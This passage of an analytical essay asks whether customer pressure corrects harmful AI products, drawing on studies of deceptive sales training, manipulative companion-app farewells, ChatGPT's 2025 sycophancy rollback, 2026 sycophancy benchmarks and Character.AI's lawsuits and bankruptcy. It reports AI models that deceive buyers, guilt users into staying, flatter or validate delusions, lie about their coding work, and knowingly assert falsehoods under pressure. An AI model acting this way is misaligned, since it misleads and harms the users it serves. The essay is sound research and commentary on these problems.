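The sales results are more modest than the summary suggests. El and Zou report that a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the larger rise in deception, Llama's win rate in comparisons rose by 5.9 percentage points and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to at most 1.43%, although its pitches sold hardly any better.

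El and Zou also checked the sales results with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims were the reason. One pitch said a watch case was silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Participants never received the products, so they couldn't complain or return a case that turned out to be plastic, as a real buyer could.

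The study therefore tests markets without repeat purchase. The audience chose only once, so a misleading seller never lost a returning customer, and *d* in the condition was zero by design. This is realistic for a campaign message or a viral post, whose readers may never learn that a claim was false, but less so for a shop that depends on its reputation. El and Zou also note that such deception usually harms the public, while the organisation responsible pays only if a court finds it liable.

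### Companion apps and heavy use

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,200 user farewells across six popular AI companion apps and found that roughly two in five received a manipulative reply. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something interesting the user would miss.

The researchers then reproduced these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. People who received them engaged with the chatbot up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as people who received an ordinary farewell. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A company that measured only time in the app would count the extra engagement as a success.

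The same replies also made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app or criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or controlling. This partly supports the forecast, because users noticed the manipulation and disliked it. But a firm that discounts the future heavily might keep sending the messages, because the extra conversation comes immediately and the cancellations come later.

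In a trial published in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and dependent than text users, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

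Across all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. The researchers did not control how long anyone used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. Either way, a firm that uses engagement to judge how well it serves its users would count many of those doing worst among its most satisfied customers.

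On the Demand test, these experiments favour the forecast when users want a correct answer and count against it when they want support. They offer little evidence about correction, because no firm in them had to repair a product, but the Grok episode is evidence against the forecast on the Sufficiency test. The Reach test looks hardest to pass, since people in several experiments could not tell that the advice they trusted was flattery.

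## ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 and OpenAI's response

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In the experiments above, researchers decided how the model behaved and tested its flattery on volunteers, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly on the approval of real customers. OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake, and the second describes the company's training and testing in unusual detail.

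### A reward made from thumbs-up clicks

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers first train each update on example answers written by people or other AI systems, and then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior), and whether users like it.

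The April update combined changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

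A hypothetical example shows how adding a new signal can weaken an existing one. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average, the candid answer wins as long as the thumbs signal has less than a third of the weight. At 30%, the candid answer leads by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI did not disclose its real weights, but a modest change in them could have been enough to cause this shift.

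OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure, since people have time to tire of empty praise. But it still measures what users like, and some users remain satisfied with a product that is bad for them.

### Good numbers and a bad feeling

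OpenAI had several chances to catch the model's sycophancy before release. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally produced good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

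OpenAI asks experienced model designers to try each new version in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Some who tried this update reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company weighed these subjective impressions against favourable numbers and released the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

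OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty model for four or five days.

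OpenAI also promised to let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its process. It acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

### What employees told The New York Times

In November 2025, *The New York Times* published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation that described the commercial context of the decision. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

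Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI hired a measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, which was "controversial at the time". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said a series of strange emails in March 2025 alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before. The senders had written to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders about extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no person ever had.

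The details of the April decision come from unnamed sources. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to the winning version, known internally as HH. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

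If these employees are right, some staff had identified the fault by name before the release, whereas OpenAI mentions only a vague unease. The accounts can both be true, because a team can discuss a problem without formally reporting it. In both accounts, user approval outweighed staff doubts. OpenAI also says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things, which makes the claim about daily returns plausible but doesn't confirm it.

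OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company built ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She said it also looked at whether users returned, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan criticised that inference in their model of impulsive users, since people also return to things they can't put down. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have built one too.

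The rollback was also less complete than it first appeared. OpenAI said it had restored a model with more balanced responses, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, released in late March, was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The company adjusted the system prompt, though its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that this has less effect than further training.

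OpenAI withdrew the most conspicuously flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but left a milder one as the default for months, until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Case reports cannot establish how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

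### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, having trained it to be less sycophantic. Its staff scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations like those of real users, then used the scores as a reward signal. A different reward signal had caused the earlier sycophancy. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower means less sycophantic. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

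These are the company's own measurements, but outside researchers also found an improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reported on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with the two models. In the chat app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. A commentary on the launch, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, accepted that subtler flattery was a large improvement over the obvious kind, but warned that penalising the flattery a grader can recognise may eventually teach a model to flatter in ways that nobody notices.

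OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users objected. People who had grown attached to the older model protested that its successor was cold. Altman answered on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and restored the model for paying customers. This took a few days according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and less than 24 hours according to *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (Techzine).

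OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5 itself. In an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum, the company promised a "warmer and friendlier" model that would use small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The developer who started the thread was unhappy that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers where it hadn't before.

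The pressure to please users continued into the autumn. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley had declared a "Code Orange" in October. He reportedly wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said publicly that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could allow ChatGPT to act more like a friend again. Customers could now choose its personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

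On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, while leaving it available through the API, the service that lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own software. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to adapt and preferred its "conversational style and warmth", and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Some of them protested again, and others began building their own copies through the API.

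Quiroz-Gutierrez converts the 0.1% into about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions of users, so the true number may be several times higher. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. Even so, the group was small enough for the company to overrule it.

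### How many users were in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave the company's first estimates of the share of users who showed signs of serious distress or dependence. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

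| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes any suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap.

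The estimates are rough because these conversations are rare. OpenAI explains that a detector sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag some healthy people. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would add 400,000 people to an estimate. The method also misses users who hide their distress. OpenAI expected that its figures might change significantly as its methods improved.

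The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because people who are already ill or lonely may turn to a chatbot, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use one. For judging the forecast, how ChatGPT responded to these users matters more than whether it caused their distress.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 handled difficult mental health conversations much better in October 2025 than in August. The company tested both versions on more than 1,000 such conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. The October version met OpenAI's standards in 92% of them, while the August version, which users had rejected as too cold, met them in only 27%. In conversations about emotional reliance, the rates were 97% and 50%.

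Clinicians also found an improvement, though a smaller one. They rated 39% to 52% fewer answers as undesirable from the October model than from GPT-4o. But pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so no model could satisfy all of them.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Measurements from 2026 show large differences in flattery between competing firms' models. If customers reliably punished flattery, the firms should by now have reduced it to similar levels. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who holds a mistaken belief and defends it for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model abandoned the correct position and asserted the user's belief as its own. Of the 200 opening questions, half assumed something false and half contained a stereotype.

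| Model | Collapsed on a false fact within 5 turns | Collapsed on a false fact within 25 turns | Collapsed on a stereotype within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The models got between 2% and 8% of the factual questions wrong from the start, so a few of their failures on facts came from gaps in their knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have raised its own score. Few users argue for 25 turns, but people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day in 2025 did have conversations that long.

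Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, the reasoning still contained the correct position. When pressed to agree that traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and then agreed, so better knowledge would not have prevented such an answer.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy separately from warmth, so that a model would not be marked down for acknowledging that a user was upset. It tested eight widely used models in deliberately difficult scenarios, each with five messages from a simulated user. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in. When told to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive instead. OpenAI faced a similar trade-off in August 2025, when its less flattering model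 lacked the warmth some customers wanted.

Google's models again did badly in two other comparisons. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares ten models' answers to people in real-life conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), researchers gave five models the same conversation with an increasingly delusional user. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro responded dangerously and tended to get worse as the conversation grew longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective.

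Rankings like these depend on what a test counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on one well-known benchmark, which tested whether models abandoned correct facts, and as the least sycophantic on another, which tested how they gave personal advice. GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on the second benchmark, despite OpenAI's reported progress. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualified.

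Most researchers also test models through the API, while most people use an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the API and the app for OpenAI's models, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) extended the comparison to products from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Claude flattered people most on subjects where they can't easily check the advice and may be hoping for support.

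### Did customers cause the fault or cure it?

The episode can be read as support for the forecast, because OpenAI released a bad product, customers complained, and the company removed it within days without a court or regulator having to intervene. OpenAI then added tests and trained a much less sycophantic successor. Most users moved to the newer models, and the company eventually retired GPT-4o over the objections of users who still liked it. By 2026, OpenAI's models were among the more resistant to pressure in two comparisons.

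On the opposite reading, customers' approval caused the flattery. OpenAI used their clicks in the reward signal, its managers ignored the staff's doubts because of users' responses in the A/B test, and it brought GPT-4o back because users were fond of it. LeCun's argument that people will not want harmful machines doesn't fit this part of the story, because some users wanted GPT-4o enough to protest when OpenAI withdrew it.

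Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, give reason to doubt that users' approval is the main cause of sycophancy in general. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were at the end of training. Later training on people's preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore put more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the examples, than on users.

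Their result may explain why GPT-4o flattered people before the April update. It is less useful for explaining the update itself, because none of the three models learned from the live clicks of a mass audience, which OpenAI named as a likely contributor to the sudden change. Yang and colleagues also studied ordinary training recipes, whereas OpenAI's change had unbalanced a recipe that had been working tolerably well.

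The two readings partly describe different customers and different degrees of flattery. The version called HH praised people so crudely that vocal users mocked it. Some customers enjoyed its milder predecessor, which OpenAI kept as the default for months. In terms of the repeat-purchase condition, the chance that a customer would notice the flattery, mind it and leave was probably high for HH and low for its predecessor. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a figure for cancelled subscriptions, so we can't tell how much money the company stood to lose in either case, and public embarrassment may have mattered more than lost sales.

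In a 2025 discussion on an AI safety forum about whether customers would pay for AI they could trust, one commenter described watching people, including themselves, switch to capable new models such as OpenAI's o3 even though these models blatantly lied about their work. The commenter predicted that companies would probably reduce the lying that customers noticed, which, together with the GPT-4o rollback, would make them look responsive. The commenter still counted the events as small to medium evidence against relying on consumer pressure.

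The first prediction came true quickly. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5's reasoning model deceived users in 17% of coding tasks designed to be impossible, compared with 47% for o3. But customers had already accepted o3, so this improvement is weak evidence that they would have refused to buy GPT-5 without it.

The second reading explains more of what happened, including the origin of the fault, the decision to release it and the slow repair of the milder version. The first explains the speed of the rollback, which substantially supports the forecast.

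The evidence on the Demand test is mixed, since vocal users rejected crude flattery while others paid to keep a gentler form of it. OpenAI passes the Correction test for the April update but not for the milder sycophancy that preceded it. It passes the Sufficiency test only in part, because it launched GPT-5 before the first lawsuit over a user's death but made the October improvements after it. The episode counts against the forecast on the Reach test, because OpenAI added sycophancy testing to its release process only after the public had found the problem.

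## Character.AI: a companion app from launch to bankruptcy

Character.AI sold companionship from the start, unlike ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as a general assistant and some users made a confidant. Its companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations. Its maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after two years of lawsuits over harm to children. The company's accounts suggest that customers had little to do with the bankruptcy, although it looks like a market punishing a harmful product, as the default-alignment forecast predicts.

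### The product and its users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, former Google researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened the service to the public in 2022. Users write a character's description and personality, then publish the character for others to talk to. In a January 2026 complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General noted that the characters include celebrities and figures from fiction, and quoted the company's marketing claim that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". Users supplied new characters for free, but the company had to moderate characters it hadn't written.

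Chatting on Character.AI was free. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, most of the company's revenue came from a $9.99 monthly subscription that added features such as voice calls with the chatbots.

Many of Character.AI's users were children. Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026) reports that the service was extremely popular with them from its earliest days, and that the company called it safe for anyone aged 13 or over. Kentucky cited company records of more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). More than 2.1 million of these, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. State officials say the company didn't check ages adequately from 2022 through 2025, so the true share was probably higher.

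Active users also spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app, according to a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, calls this unusually high for any consumer app. A company that judged itself by engagement would have seen little reason to change its product.

Shortly after the first lawsuit, Harrison Dupré and her colleagues at the news site Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. They were often described as experts in suicide prevention, but the conversations turned into role-play that romanticised suicide. When the reporters told one character that they wanted help from other people, it replied as if offended and discouraged them from calling a crisis line. The company could have found these characters too, since outsiders were able to.

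### Google's deal and the first lawsuit

In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's technology and hired its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, and some of its research staff. The two had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built there. PYMNTS counts at least six similar deals since early 2024 and says they often leave the remaining start-up struggling to survive. To save money, Character Technologies later stopped building its own large models and adapted open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

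In October 2024, two months after the deal, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide early that year, aged 14, after months of intimate conversations with characters on the app. Her complaint, as summarised by Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Families in Texas brought a similar case that December.

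The forecast's repeat-purchase condition assumes that whoever saves money on a careless product will later lose sales. Character.AI's founders had moved to Google, and Google's money had arrived, before any plaintiff sought damages for the alleged harm. By then, departing customers could do little to either founder, but a lawsuit still could, because Garcia named them personally.

The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway denied most of that request, saying she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product and claims against Google.

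A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not determine what caused the boy's death. It did make a trial possible, and any company selling companion chatbots then had to plan for the possibility of paying damages.

The trial never took place. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families, without publishing the terms. Garcia's case was dismissed in October 2026, the month of the bankruptcy, with no finding of liability. The families' claims about the app therefore remain allegations.

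Their lawsuits also drew in the states. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states, including Massachusetts, began investigations after Garcia's suit. Kentucky sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board went to court over a character that had allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor.

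### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended conversations with its characters, the app's main feature. It restricted these conversations in stages before ending them. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a statement in which the company described the steps as "more conservative than our peers". Nobody had ordered the company to do this, and few technology companies have given up a whole group of existing users in this way.

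The timing makes it hard to credit the market with the ban, though. It came a year after Garcia's suit, five months after Judge Conway's ruling and more than a year and a half after the boy's death. Federal regulators had questioned the company about minors in September 2025, and California had enacted a law on companion chatbots two weeks before the announcement. The company itself cited press reports and questions from regulators. Its earlier, smaller changes for minors also came in response to Garcia's suit, since it announced them the week the suit was filed.

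Bot Mutiny reports that state attorneys general did not think the ban was enough. In their view, it covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, those users can get around it, and it leaves out Stories, another feature of the app. They added that the ban "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser."

The ban's effect on usage is difficult to measure. PYMNTS reports 20 million monthly users in February 2025, and Adams put the number at about 12 million in October 2026. Rijo notes that Adams did not say whether his count came from before or after the ban, and the same is true of the figure of 120 minutes a day. If both user counts are accurate and the second is recent, the app lost about 8 million users, or 40%.

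Minors who gave their real age can account for only part of that fall. If they made up a tenth of users worldwide, as they did of American accounts, the ban removed about 2 million people. The ban could explain the whole fall only if about 40% of users were minors, four times the declared share. That isn't impossible, since the company had relied on users to state their age. But it had also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and moved to cheaper models, and either change could have driven adults away.

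### Income and costs

Adams came from a financial advisory firm and took over after Disney had hired his predecessor. He filed his declaration the day after the bankruptcy petition. Much of what follows comes from Rijo's account of the declaration and from the news site 404 Media, whose figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The 2025 revenue figure is from PYMNTS, which put annualised revenue at about $30 million that summer.

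| Year | Computing costs per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions (January) |
| 2025 | $10 million | about $2.5 million (mid-year) |
| 2026 | about $7 million (January to August) | $5.3 million (August), of which $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising |

Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times". In January 2024, before any lawsuit, subscriptions brought in less than a twentieth of the company's average monthly spending on computing that year. The company then cut its computing bill by about half by renting cheaper chips and giving up on its own large models, and looked for more ways to earn money from existing users. It launched advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

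Advertising grew fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026, until it supplied almost half of revenue. A subscriber who chats for two hours a day pays the same $9.99 as one who chats for ten minutes, but costs more to serve. Advertisers pay for users' attention, so long sessions began to add revenue as well as costs. A company paid for attention also has more reason to send manipulative farewells, even if they annoy users.

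In August 2026, Character.AI was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Staff were also leaving, and the company told the court that many employees had begun to doubt it would survive.

### What brought the company down

The company has given several explanations for its bankruptcy. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court it blamed high costs, along with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company listed enormous legal costs among the causes but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them.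 Because the company has been accused of harming children, it has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation based on the price of computing.

By its own figures, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits from January to August 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Its highest monthly revenue was $5.3 million, less than its average monthly spending on computing alone. Even if it had earned that much every month and had no legal, marketing or other expenses, it would have lost about $4 million a month.

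Legal fees can explain at most about half of the August loss if computing and staff cost their usual $9.5 million. Revenue of $5.3 million and a loss of $8 million to $9 million imply total costs of about $14 million, which would leave between $4 million and $5 million for everything else, including lawyers and marketing. But the settlements may not appear in these operating figures.

But a company that loses money every month depends on investors, and the lawsuits probably did more damage there. Rijo interprets the declaration to mean that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. According to Bot Mutiny, Koebler thinks many AI companies have similar costs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, and Google and Meta can cover their losses from advertising. Investors valued Character Technologies at $1 billion in 2023. In the summer of 2025, after Judge Conway's ruling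 but before the age ban, the company was still exploring a sale or new funding, and PYMNTS used the same $1 billion as its reference price. The company was bankrupt fourteen months later.

High costs therefore made the company depend on outside money, and the threat of liability made that money harder to find. The published figures don't show whether investors would have kept funding the company without the lawsuits. Other chatbot start-ups without unusual legal trouble have also sold their staff to larger companies, and Character Technologies had lost its founders before Garcia sued.

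The age ban seems to have mattered least to revenue. Subscription income peaked at $2.8 million a month in August 2026, well after the ban began. The company attributed the growth partly to increased marketing spending, and minors may have paid for few subscriptions. If the ban hurt the company, it probably did so by shrinking its advertising audience and making it look smaller to a buyer.

The forecast relies on customers, who could have punished the company by leaving or refusing to pay. Some did leave, but none of the figures links their departure to the allegations about suicides, sexual content or chatbots posing as doctors. Monthly revenue more than doubled while those allegations became widely known. If 12 million people were using the app in August 2026, the company earned about 44 cents per user that month, compared with roughly 13 cents in mid-2025. Its subscription income was equivalent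 to about 280,000 full-price subscriptions, twice the 139,000 subscribers that Rijo's site reported for December 2024.

Customers also had little power over Character Technologies because Klein and Leffler's mechanism depends on profit from returning customers, and the company made none. It spent about 58 cents per user per month on computing and earned 44 cents in revenue, so a user who left in disgust would on average have saved it money. But losing users would have hurt its growth, which matters to investors, so anything that made the app absorbing was valuable even while it lost money.

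Parents might have been stricter customers, but they were not using the product. A parent who wanted to know what a character had told a child generally had to look through the child's phone. The families who sued learned of the harm after it had happened.

### The sale and the states' terms

The bankruptcy put the app and its users' conversations up for auction. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court about the sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counts nine conditions that they wanted any buyer to meet. Four concerned safety:

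- checks on age that go beyond asking for a date of birth
- limits on open-ended chat for minors
- the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in a crisis

The other five dealt mainly with privacy and honesty. A buyer would have to run a privacy programme, let people opt out of targeted advertising on all their devices, and train models on conversations only as far as users or their parents had agreed. It would also have to stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human. Users would get a chance to delete their data before any sale. The states had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy.

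According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, the standard contract that the company offered to buyers in November contained none of these nine conditions. It also excluded state investigations from the problems that would count as materially harming the business. The judge, Brendan Shannon, had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules. Government lawyers secured one safeguard, a privacy ombudsman, whom the office overseeing bankruptcy cases appointed on 18 November.

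The repeat-purchase condition predicts this indifference. A company protects its users' secrets partly because it wants those users to return, and a company about to hand over its business no longer has that reason. The duty then falls on the buyer, who may care about the app's reputation or may want only the data. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. The bidder offered $10 million in cash, under terms that did not oblige it to keep existing privacy protections. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret.

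In late November, a larger coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the bidder and its terms. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), they wanted any sale to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. They also objected that the company had told bidders about its safety failures and legal risks but had not given the same information to the court, the states or its users.

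Jones argues that removing the conversations would not go far enough, because the company trained its models on what users wrote. Kentucky alleges that the company trained on children's personal disclosures and concealed this. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission required the diet company WW International to destroy models built with data improperly collected from children, and Jones thinks the bankruptcy judge should consider the same remedy.

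The company announced the result of the auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the models with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which in 2025 had ordered the company to stop using its characters without permission, agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and certain legal claims. Smirks and Pangs belongs to Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

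The company also said that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. It denied that it was selling data, saying that adults' information would move with the app so that they could keep their characters and chat histories. The promise about minors met one of the demands that 42 state attorneys general had made about a week earlier, but it cannot protect children whom the company has recorded as adults.

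Neither sale is final. Judge Shannon has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and if he approves the sales, the company expects to complete both around the end of the month. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, is prepared to buy the app if the first sale falls through.

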